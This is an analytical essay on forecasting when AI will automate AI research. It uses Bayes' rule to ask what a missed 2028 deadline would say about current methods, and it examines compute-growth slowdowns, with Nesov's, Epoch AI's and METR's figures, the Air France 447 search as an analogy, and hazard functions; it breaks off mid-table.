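Governments have started to use these terms in their planning. Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030. Each has a rule for how the length of software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate would grow from its 2025 level. They count a day as 24 hours of work, so their "2 days" is 48 hours, more than a working week.

| OECD scenario | Rule for task length | Software task length in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
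|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

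The rules are clear and do not depend on causes, but "slows" is a slowdown only on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before and adds twice as many hours, so the hours gained per month rise by about half with each doubling.

The verbal definitions are less careful. In the OECD's summary, progress stalls when existing machine-learning approaches "begin to hit fundamental limits" and no innovation as important as the transformer appears. It slows when deep learning matures and developers have already found the easy improvements. Both definitions include a diagnosis of the methods, but they refer to different layers of the paradigm. In the fuller description, Hobbs and colleagues add that a policy change could produce the same stall, and they count a drop in investment among the possible "fundamental limits".

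The *International AI Safety Report*, which adopted the OECD's scenarios, likewise lists a drop in investment among the ways current approaches might hit those limits, although a drop in investment is not a limit of the methods. A minister who read in 2029 that the "progress stalls" scenario had come true could easily conclude that the methods had failed, even if progress had stalled only because funding ran out.

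*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, sorts five scenarios into three trajectories, defined by what AI can do by 2030. If progress has slowed, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it has continued, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and if it has taken off, AI beats experts at virtually all of them. Progress doesn't stop in any of the trajectories. Even in a severe slowdown, the office expects some gains from building existing models into better products. That is plausible, but a measure of how useful AI products are could then keep rising after the models themselves had stalled.

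Neither body assigns probabilities. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", and the paper uses information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when it came out, METR's figure for software tasks had reached 12 hours, three times the level at which progress stops until 2030 in the OECD's stall scenario. A stall could still begin now, but it would leave researchers with far more useful AI than the OECD described.

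## What a miss says about the paradigm

If AI research is not automated by the predicted date, either the methods have a flaw, or they are sound and needed more time. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation afterward is proportional to how likely it seemed beforehand multiplied by how likely it made the miss.

### From a forecast to a verdict

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that current methods suffice to automate AI research, meaning they have no paradigm flaw. If they do suffice, the forecaster gives a 75% chance that they succeed by the end of 2028. In 100 imagined futures, the methods meet the deadline in 60, are late in 20, and have a flaw in 20. A miss rules out the first 60, and half of the remaining 40 contain a flaw, so the forecaster's estimated chance of a flaw should rise from 20% to 50%.

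Write *s* for the prior chance that the methods suffice, and *q* for the chance that they deliver by the date if they do. Then

P(flaw, given a miss) = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *sq*).

The numerator is the probability that the paradigm is flawed, and the denominator is the probability that AI misses the deadline. The product *sq* is the forecast probability that AI meets the deadline. Clark put it at 0.6, so his denominator is 0.4. He did not give *s* and *q* separately, but his conclusion depends on their individual values.

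| *s*, chance that the methods suffice | *q* needed for a 60% forecast | Chance of a flaw before the deadline | Chance of a flaw after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.64 | 94% | 36% | 90% |

In every row, the miss multiplies the earlier probability of a flaw by 1/0.4, or 2.5. To be 90% sure of a flaw after the miss, Clark must start with a 36% chance of one and believe that sufficient methods would almost surely (*q* of about 94%) automate AI research by the end of 2028. His sentence literally expresses complete certainty, which requires *q* = 1.

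Clark's figure for 2027 makes 94% harder to defend. If *s* is 0.64, a 30% chance by the end of 2027 means that sufficient methods have a 47% chance of delivering by then. For that chance to reach 94% a year later, Clark would have to be nearly certain that sufficient methods will deliver by the end of 2028, while being about evenly split on whether they will deliver by the end of 2027.

A miss is more informative when the forecast was bolder, because it multiplies the forecaster's doubt about the paradigm by 1/(1 − *sq*). Redwood Research gave a little under 30%, so a miss would multiply its doubt by only about 1.4. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. AGI is a different milestone, but by the same arithmetic a miss should now multiply his doubt by 2.9 instead of 2. Clark wrote in October that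 2027 looked more likely. If his figure has since risen to, say, 75%, his multiplier is now 4.

### Four premises, four objections

The formula lets us infer a flaw in the paradigm from a missed date only if each of the following is true, or nearly true.

1. *The milestone is well defined, and outsiders can tell whether AI reached it.* Companies and forecasters word it in at least six ways, and a company could succeed in secret. Secrecy alone does modest damage. If one success in ten stayed hidden, apparent misses would make up 46% of futures instead of 40%, and the forecaster who began with 20% doubt would reach 43% instead of 50%. The wording matters more, because a company that merely prefers to keep supervisors would miss the strictest versions.

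2. *Sufficient methods would have been on time.* This is the claim that *q* is close to 1. Sound methods can be late for many reasons, and Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists compute shortages separately from fundamental limits of the paradigm among the causes of a late AGI. Forecasters' own revisions also show how poorly anyone knows the schedule. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put full automation within three years at roughly half its earlier likelihood. By April 2026 Redwood had revised its forecast sharply the other way, and its post on software tasks called its guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". It also offered a way in which sound methods could run late. Judgment may improve mainly through pretraining, which it guessed was advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Sherburn's results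 suggest that research taste has since improved faster than Redwood expected, so even the reasons for lateness are hard to forecast.

3. *Nothing outside the methods held them back.* A law, a pause or a war would lower *q*. How much that weakens the inference depends on the length of the delay.

4. *No new method arrived in between.* The formula assumes that flawed methods never deliver by the deadline, but somebody might fix the flaw first. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate about AGI, took the turn to reasoning models as a sign that the leading companies could. If a flaw has a 20% chance of a timely repair, a miss is no longer certain in the flawed futures. With *s* still at 0.8 and the overall forecast at 60%, the chance of a flaw after a miss falls from 50% to 40%.

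A new method also makes a missed deadline harder to interpret. If developers replaced a central part of the recipe in 2027 and still missed the 2028 deadline, the miss would be evidence about the new recipe, and the old one would never have been fully tested.

### What an outside delay does to the evidence

Keep *s* at 0.8 and let a long legal halt cut *q* from 0.75 to 0.3. After a miss, the chance of a flaw is

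0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.76 ≈ 26%.

It was 20% before the deadline, so the forecaster has learned very little.

Clark's forecasts show how long such a halt would have to be. They rise by 30 percentage points a year from zero at the end of 2026, so for *s* = 0.8, *q* rises by 37.5 points a year. If *q* rises evenly and a halt only delays the schedule, each month of delay lowers *q* by about 3 points.

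| Length of the delay | *q* at the end of 2028 | Chance of a flaw after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
| 2 months | 69% | 44% |
| 6 months | 56% | 36% |
| 12 months | 38% | 29% |

A *q* of 0.3 corresponds to a halt of a little over 14 months, while Lifland's median estimate of the delay from Amodei's proposed speed limit is two months. Someone who blames a miss on the speed limit alone can lower the probability of a paradigm flaw by about six percentage points.

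If Clark's 60% allows for pauses, a year without one should raise *q*. Suppose he gave a 20% chance to a pause that would cut *q* to 0.3. For *q* to average 0.75, it must be about 0.86 without a pause. A miss without a pause would then raise the chance of a flaw from 20% to 65%.

A halt to research can itself be evidence about the methods, because governments are more likely to stop research that seems about to succeed. If a halt is twice as likely when the methods suffice as when they are flawed, learning of one lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 11%. A miss then raises it to only 15%, so the forecaster ends with less doubt about the methods than at the start. This applies to a ban that lawmakers pass because self-improving AI looks imminent. OpenAI's pauses over misbehaving models could instead be evidence of a flaw.

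### A near miss and a distant miss

If the prediction is scored only as right or wrong, two very different outcomes count as the same miss. By the predicted date, AI might do 95% of the research at the leading company, with people choosing the projects, or it might do 30%, the same share as two years earlier. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to take this difference into account, but needs to say beforehand how likely each outcome would be if the methods were sound but progress was slower than predicted, and how likely if the methods had a flaw.

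The percentages in the two middle columns here are only illustrative. The forecaster starts from the 50% that a bare miss would justify.

| AI's share of the research at the deadline | Likelihood if the methods are sound but late | Likelihood if the methods have a flaw | Chance of a flaw after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% to 80% | 30% | 35% | 54% |
| Over 80% | 60% | 15% | 20% |

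The near miss brings the forecaster's probability of a flaw back to 20%, where it was before the deadline. But this depends on the 15% in the bottom row. Someone who thinks the flaw lies in choosing what to work on would expect AI to do over 80% of the work even if the methods are flawed. With 60% in both columns, the near miss leaves the chance of a flaw at 50%.

The argument then depends on what the forecaster measures. Companies already publish several measures, and the results differ widely. In late November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister a letter about AI that helps to build AI. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the letter cites Anthropic's figures for August, when AI took a substantial part in over 90% of the company's research work. Claude did most of the work in 26% of research tasks, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company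 had seen no fully autonomous development of a new model. Anthropic could therefore report over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on the measure. Much of the data also comes from developers' internal estimates.

Judgment separates the hypotheses better than code output does, since AI could end up writing nearly all the code whether its methods are sound or flawed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the paradigm were flawed, a figure like that could level off at 70% while the share of code written by AI still rose.

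People disagree about whether such measures lie on the same scale as the milestone. In a comment on a forecast update on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader pointed out that a multiplier on human coders, however large, produces nothing when there are no human coders. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for the distance left. The reader has a point about the last step, because a company with enormous speed-ups may still need one person whose contribution AI cannot replace. In that case, a near miss would look the same as a flaw in the paradigm.

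Staff surveys are weak evidence for any of this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. There is now evidence of such acceleration. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, reports in a letter to a House of Commons committee that METR found the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development, though with substantial uncertainty.

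### The aircraft in the area already searched

When a search for a lost ship or aircraft fails, the searchers face the same question of whether the wreck is somewhere else or they missed it. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they handled four such failures.

The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, and two years of searching did not find the wreck. The French accident investigators then asked the team for a map of where it was likely to be. The team drew 75,000 possible positions from the evidence available before the search and gave them equal weights. After each failed search, it multiplied each weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck at that position, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Put "the methods suffice" in place of "the wreck lies here",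 and *q* in place of the chance of detection, and the remaining chance that the methods suffice is

(1 − *q*)*s* / (1 − *sq*),

which is 1 minus the chance of a flaw. Missing the deadline is a failed search of the territory called "current methods".

The searchers capped every sensor's detection rate at 0.9 because they had learned from past searches that estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. The same cap on *q* seems reasonable for Clark, who helps to run a company that builds the technology. With *q* at 0.9 and the forecast at 60%, *s* is 0.67, and a miss makes him at most 83% sure of a flaw.

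They also allowed for failures that they could not explain. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any, which seemed too unlikely if the search had worked as planned. The team therefore put a 70% chance on the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. Even a much smaller allowance would weaken Clark's inference. In the bottom row of the first table, a 10% chance that something unsuspected made 2028 a bad test lowers *q* from 94% to 84% and the chance of a flaw from 90% to 78%.

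The beacons on the flight recorders mattered most. Ships had listened for them for 31 days along the expected flight path and heard nothing. The team used survival rates in earlier crashes to estimate a 0.77 chance of detecting a beacon within range, so it reduced the weight of positions near the ships' tracks to 23% of what it had been. But the team had doubts and also drew a second map for the case where both beacons had failed. In 2011 searchers found the wreck after a week, in an area that the ships had already covered and that had a high probability on the second map. The recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a charged battery.

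Welsh (2014) observed in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed the area they had already searched was empty. He gave more credit to the people who used the search tool well than to the tool. An AI developer who takes a missed deadline as proof that the paradigm is flawed risks making the mistake the searchers avoided, and could abandon methods that needed another year.

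Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the wreck's position and the state of the beacons together. A forecaster can likewise estimate together whether the methods are sound and how fast the schedule is. Let *s* be 0.8 again, and suppose the schedule is equally likely to be fast (*q* = 0.95) or slow (*q* = 0.55), so that the average *q* is still 0.75. After a miss, the chance of a flaw is 50%, the chance of sound methods on the slow schedule is 45%, and the chance of sound methods on the fast schedule is 5%. The miss has almost ruled out sound methods on the fast schedule, which is a much firmer conclusion than any about the paradigm alone.

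### Probabilities for something that has never happened

Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog rejected the whole exercise, asking "What is the framework of applying Bayes theorem to unprecedented events?" The reader also asked where the base distribution would come from, and said a forecaster's change from 25% to 23% was like replacing two coin tosses with two coin tosses.

The complaint is partly right. With *s* anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95 and *q* from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of a flaw after a miss runs from 7% to 87%, and no theorem determines which value in that range is correct. But abandoning Bayes' rule doesn't make Clark's inference any stronger. Anyone who concludes that a miss reveals a flaw is already assuming that sound methods would probably have been on time. The formula makes that assumption explicit, so that others can dispute it.

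The lack of precedent is also only partial. Stone and colleagues argued that the probabilities had to be subjective because nobody could repeat the crash a thousand times and count where the aircraft fell. Welsh found this unconvincing, since the same team had used nine earlier crashes to build its map. AI research has comparable cases too, in the record of other technologies that people set out to build.

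Tom Davidson took this route in a 2021 report on the timing of AGI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, choosing the inputs from common sense and from historical technologies. As Epoch AI explains the method, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster picks a chance for the first year, *p*, and a number of "virtual successes", *v*, which sets how quickly failures count. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next one is

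1 / (1/*p* + *n*/*v*).

With *p* at 1% and *v* at 1, seventy years of failure since the field began in 1956 give a chance of 1/170, or 0.6%. This figure is a starting point, but it would be a foolish forecast for 2027 because it leaves out everything except the time elapsed. Evidence on what AI can now do should move it a long way.

A forecaster's probabilities can be checked only as a record, not one at a time. *On Individual Risk* (2014) proposes calibration as a minimal "sanity check", meaning that over a long run of forecasts, the proportion of events that happen should match the average probability given to them. Failing this check discredits a forecaster's probabilities, even for one-off events. Forecasts of one-off events can supply such a record. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) analyses experts' probabilities for 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013, such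 as whether European countries would ratify a bailout fund by a certain date. In its examples, the forecasts tended to converge on the right answer.

*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to researchers who study expert forecasting, was written by people who have worked in risk and insurance. It questions whether better subjective probabilities bring real benefits when the danger is a single large event, and says that decision makers are usually ill-equipped to use them. That is a good reason to ignore small differences in probability, but large ones can still matter. An investor deciding in 2029 whether to pay for the next tenfold increase in compute gains nothing from learning that the chance of a paradigm flaw is 44% instead of 50%, but might well pay at 25% and refuse at 90%.

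## Slower growth in computing power as the rival explanation

The price of the largest training systems has more than doubled every year, so investors will eventually have to refuse to pay for the next tenfold increase in compute. This is the main reason sound methods might automate AI research later than predicted. In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, estimated when the rapid growth in compute would end and how slow growth would be in the following years.

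### Nesov's arithmetic

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates training compute, usually measured in arithmetic operations, from the number of chips a company can devote to one training run, the speed of those chips, and the length of a typical run, about three and a half months.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 chips (GPT-4) | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
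| 2024 | 100,000 chips (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 chips (a site in Abilene, Texas) | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | Projected | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | Projected | $770 billion | |

The 2026 system is about 160 times as fast as the one from 2022, so speed grew 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth came from spending. The cost of a system rose about 2.35-fold a year, while the amount of computing a dollar bought rose roughly 1.4-fold. Nesov calls the projected price for 2028 borderline plausible. He thinks spending probably cannot reach the price projected for 2030 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

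Once spending stops rising, only the 1.4-fold improvement in price is left. Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster. Repeating that gain at 1.4-fold a year would take

log 2,000 / log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050.

Commenters disputed the estimate of 1.4-fold annual growth. One pointed out that the chipmaker Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing, but Nesov calculated that removing every avoidable margin would save less than three years. He accepted that the largest companies would keep getting richer. If their spending grew 1.1-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold gain would arrive around 2045. Another commenter argued that 1.4 might be too high, because better chips also depend on research budgets, which would stop growing too.

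Training text may run out at about the same time. Many large models are now mixture-of-experts designs, which need several times more text for each active parameter than ordinary networks. Nesov estimates that a model that used the whole 2026 system would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, holds about 240 trillion. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss, which nearly closes the gap for 2026. But the figure for the 2028 system is 1,400 trillion. A company that had the chips might then get less from them than before.

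### What companies spent in 2026

In October 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). That covers all of Meta's operations, including the computers that run its social networks, not just training systems. A system like the one in Abilene would cost less than a fifth of the budget. Nesov assumes that a training system can absorb two years of a company's capital spending, and on that assumption Meta could already pay for the 2028 system twice over. The 2030 system would take five and a half years of spending at Meta's 2026 rate.

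However, budgets are still growing. In 2025 Nesov put the annual capital spending of the largest cloud companies at about $80 billion. If the biggest budgets kept rising by about three-quarters a year, even $770 billion would be affordable before 2030. Lenders may not finance that growth. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports fears of an AI bubble around Anthropic's stock market debut and says the company's bonds are set for a junk rating.

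Chip supply could also limit growth in computing power. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), partly because factories could make a one-time switch from other chips to AI chips. A reply to Nesov's post predicts problems with factory capacity around 2028, even if funding continues.

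### Growth until 2030, with longer waits

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds no single compelling obstacle to continued growth in computing power before 2030. It projects that the largest models of that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The training clusters would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP, and draw gigawatts of power. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, would make up for much of the shortage of human-written text. The most credible reasons that growth might depart from the trend are a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed progress up.

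Both forecasts extrapolate trends, but Epoch's price for 2030 is about a quarter of Nesov's. At $200 billion the money looks available. The chips look harder to find. Epoch estimates that a frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it runs, and that capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in five years. A run with 1,000 times the compute, if it took no longer than today's, would therefore occupy

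2.5% × 1,000 / 64 ≈ 39%

of the world's capacity in 2030. Two companies might manage that at once, but not three, and very little would be left for customers.

Epoch AI also predicted in a 2025 essay that growth in compute would soon slow because of lead times, the wait between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory, which a $300 billion investment might require, four to five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so spending grows more slowly as lead times lengthen. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth about $15 billion in 2025, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if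 it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but around 2035 with the longer lead times.

The essay and the longer report can both be right, at least for a while. Even if a laboratory's stock of chips grows more slowly, it can give a larger share of them to its biggest training run. Epoch thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Doing so takes chips away from experiments. Lead times may also be shorter than Epoch assumes. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

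### A forecast with less compute

To estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of the length of software task that AI can complete. In the model, task length depends on effective compute, which is training compute times algorithmic efficiency. Using families of open models that differ in size but share their algorithms, they estimated that task length grows roughly as effective compute to the power 0.45, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the tasks about 2.8 times longer.

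In the other half of the model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress keeps slowing if the number of chips stays fixed. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If all research compute grows half as fast, task length doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

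The test on open models supported the assumed relationship, with one shared slope accounting for 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how well developers had balanced data and model size. But the curve flattened slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows in about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because AI reaches them later, after more years of slow growth. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a 50% success rate on week-long tasks would come seven years late rather than two.

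Progress in 2026 has overtaken part of this forecast. Early in the year, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours, which is fewer than four doublings from a month of work (about 160 hours). At the old pace, AI would reach a month in the spring of 2028, before most of the slowdown. But a system that does research without people has to be reliable, and reliable work is further off. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, warns that METR's test has mostly saturated at the 50% success level, and puts the best public models at a little over an hour at 80%. From there, a month of work is about seven doublings away, or four years at the old pace, and the slowdown would fall in the middle of that period.

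The model applies only where AI has not taken over research, because it assumes that chips, never researchers, limit progress in algorithms. Nesov's projection similarly assumes that AI has not become a transformative success by about 2029. Both therefore describe futures in which Clark's deadline is missed, and missing it could help cause the slowdown. Investors who had paid for automated research and not received it might stop increasing their budgets. Progress would then slow sharply just after the deadline, as people would expect from Clark's sentence, even if nothing was wrong with the methods.

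### Why 2028 is too early for this excuse

One reply to Nesov argued that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to use a much larger system, and researchers with a fixed number of chips keep finding improvements for a while before the returns diminish. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring had stopped in 2025, the rate of algorithmic progress would have taken two or three years to halve.

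By that reasoning, a slowdown in compute growth that begins in 2028 cannot explain a miss in December 2028. Growth would have had to slow by about 2026, and there is no sign that it did. Compute therefore gives little reason to lower *q* for 2028, and a miss should still raise the probability of a paradigm flaw from 20% to about 50%.

Slower growth in computing power becomes a much better excuse a few years later, because anyone who waits until 2032 to judge the methods will be judging them during the slowdown. By the end of 2030, the methods would have had most of the compute that rapid spending can buy, and the slowdown would hardly have begun to hold back progress, so that may be a fairer date. It depends on one commenter's estimate of the lag, though, and a crash in funding in 2027 would bring both the slowdown and the fairer date forward.

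A slowdown also changes what a long wait after 2028 would mean. Suppose the methods are sound but, at the deadline, need ten times more training compute to automate research, with no help from better algorithms. If compute grew 3.55-fold a year, they would have enough in 1.8 years, by late 2030. At 1.4-fold a year, it would take 6.8 years, until late 2035. The same small shortfall could therefore cause a brief delay or one long enough to look as if the methods had reached their limit, depending on when spending levels off. Slower growth would also lower the yearly odds of reaching the milestone.

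### Progress without larger training runs

All of this assumes that progress depends on bigger training systems. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken this assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a third of what Nesov estimated for the largest models of 2024 and about a fortieth of what he thought a 2026 system could supply.

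Kaplan also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, progress does not need a $770 billion training system, and the lack of one would not explain much.

Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more compute, Nesov replied in a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong thread. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier raised the possibility that Mythos was an unusually large jump in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who says he resigned from Anthropic in September, claims the company could now retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original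 compute. These accounts are consistent if a large run reaches a new level of ability and better algorithms then make that level reachable with less compute. In that case, compute would still affect who reaches a new level first.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, provides the best outside check. It "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining results have also been improving about seven times faster since early 2026. But METR's finding concerns only the acceleration, so growth in compute could still account for a steady part of the progress. It also covers only the compute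 used to train models, which is a small part of what laboratories use.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training runs use only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. A company can therefore keep its final runs small and still need more chips every year.

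The effect of slower compute growth on AI progress depends mainly on this point. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. I take that as the rate of algorithmic progress and assume that training compute grows at Nesov's rates.

| | Training compute, growth a year | Algorithms, growth a year | Time for a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute |
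|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.55-fold | 6-fold | 2.3 years |
| After it, if algorithms need no extra chips | 1.4-fold | 6-fold | 3.2 years |
| After it, if algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 8.5 years |

In the middle row, progress continues at 70% of its old pace, and few people outside the field would notice. In the bottom row, it continues at 27%. Whitfill and colleagues assume the bottom row, but they also tried a version in which human researchers contribute alongside chips. In that version, halving the growth of compute while hiring continued cut the growth of task length by 45% instead of 50%, so staff made little difference. They did not model AI systems as researchers. If AI systems made better use of each experiment, as the results on research taste suggest they could, the outcome would move towards the middle row.

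Many algorithms also work better in larger training runs, so some of the measured progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale and reports that some compute-dependent improvements gave little benefit or did harm at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had held compute at the 2025 level, the new algorithms would have matched the old ones with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes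 that the bias is real but probably small, because companies seem to measure their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is close to a natural experiment, because American export controls limited its supply of advanced chips. It trained its V3 model, which was close to the frontier, with about 2.8 million chip-hours. That is on the order of 10²⁴ operations, roughly a hundredth of what Nesov estimates for the largest American models of 2024. This shows that a company with few chips can make very efficient models, but DeepSeek could build on ideas that richer laboratories had already tested at scale. If every laboratory faced the same limit on chips, none would have that advantage.

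## How a forecast should change as the date passes

Suppose nobody has automated AI research by 1 January 2029, and no pause or chip shortage explains the delay. Clark's sentence is about what this would mean for the methods. An investor or a minister would also want to know the chance that the milestone arrives in 2029. Statisticians call this a hazard, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

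Clark's May 2026 forecast gave a 30% chance that the milestone would be reached by the end of 2027 and a further 30% chance that it would be reached in 2028. If 2027 ends without the milestone, his figures imply that the chance for 2028 rises from 30% to 30/70, or about 43%. If 2028 also ends without it, the chance for 2029 could rise again or fall to almost nothing, depending on beliefs that his two figures don't settle.

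### A letter in a desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) poses a puzzle about a missing letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and elsewhere the other 20%. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The owner opens the drawers one at a time.

Each drawer starts with a 10% chance, so the 20% for "somewhere else" equals the chance of two more drawers. That makes ten equally likely places, eight of them in the desk, and each empty drawer rules one out. After seven empty drawers, three places remain and one of them is in the desk.

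| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

After each empty drawer, the owner should be less confident that the item is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist who was expecting a call from his dean between 10 and 11 in the morning. He was putting bottles of flies to sleep to examine them, and an interruption would let them wake and escape. By 10:30 he thought it less and less likely that the dean would call at all, yet he grew more nervous with each new bottle, and he was right on both counts.

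The chance for the next year has the same two parts:

chance for next year = confidence × timing.

Confidence is the chance that the methods suffice, given the failures so far. Timing is the chance that the methods deliver in a given year, if they suffice and haven't delivered yet. In the desk example, confidence falls from 80% to 33% by the time only one drawer is left, while timing rises from one in eight to certainty.

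Only a forecaster who starts out certain that an event will happen stays certain as the predicted date passes without it. In one Sherlock Holmes story, the detective knows that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl, so each empty bust he smashes raises the probability that the next one holds it, until the last is certain to. If he had started with a 50% chance that any of the busts held the pearl, that chance would have fallen to one in seven by the time only one bust was left.

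### A cliff, a slope and a rise

To end up 90% sure of a flaw after a miss, Clark would have to start with a 36% chance of one. His confidence in the methods at the start of 2028 would then be 34/70, or 49%, and the chance that they deliver that year if they work would be 30/34, or 88%. Multiplying the two gives the 43% again. If 2028 also passed without automation, his confidence in the methods would be 10%. That 10% has to cover 2029 and every later year, so the hazard would fall from 43% in 2028 to at most 10% in 2029, unless a new invention added to it.

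Other beliefs fit his published figures equally well. The three imaginary forecasters in this table all give a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Each row divides up 100 possible futures.

| What the forecaster thinks of sound methods | By end of 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 | Later | Never, with current methods | Chance for 2029 after a miss |
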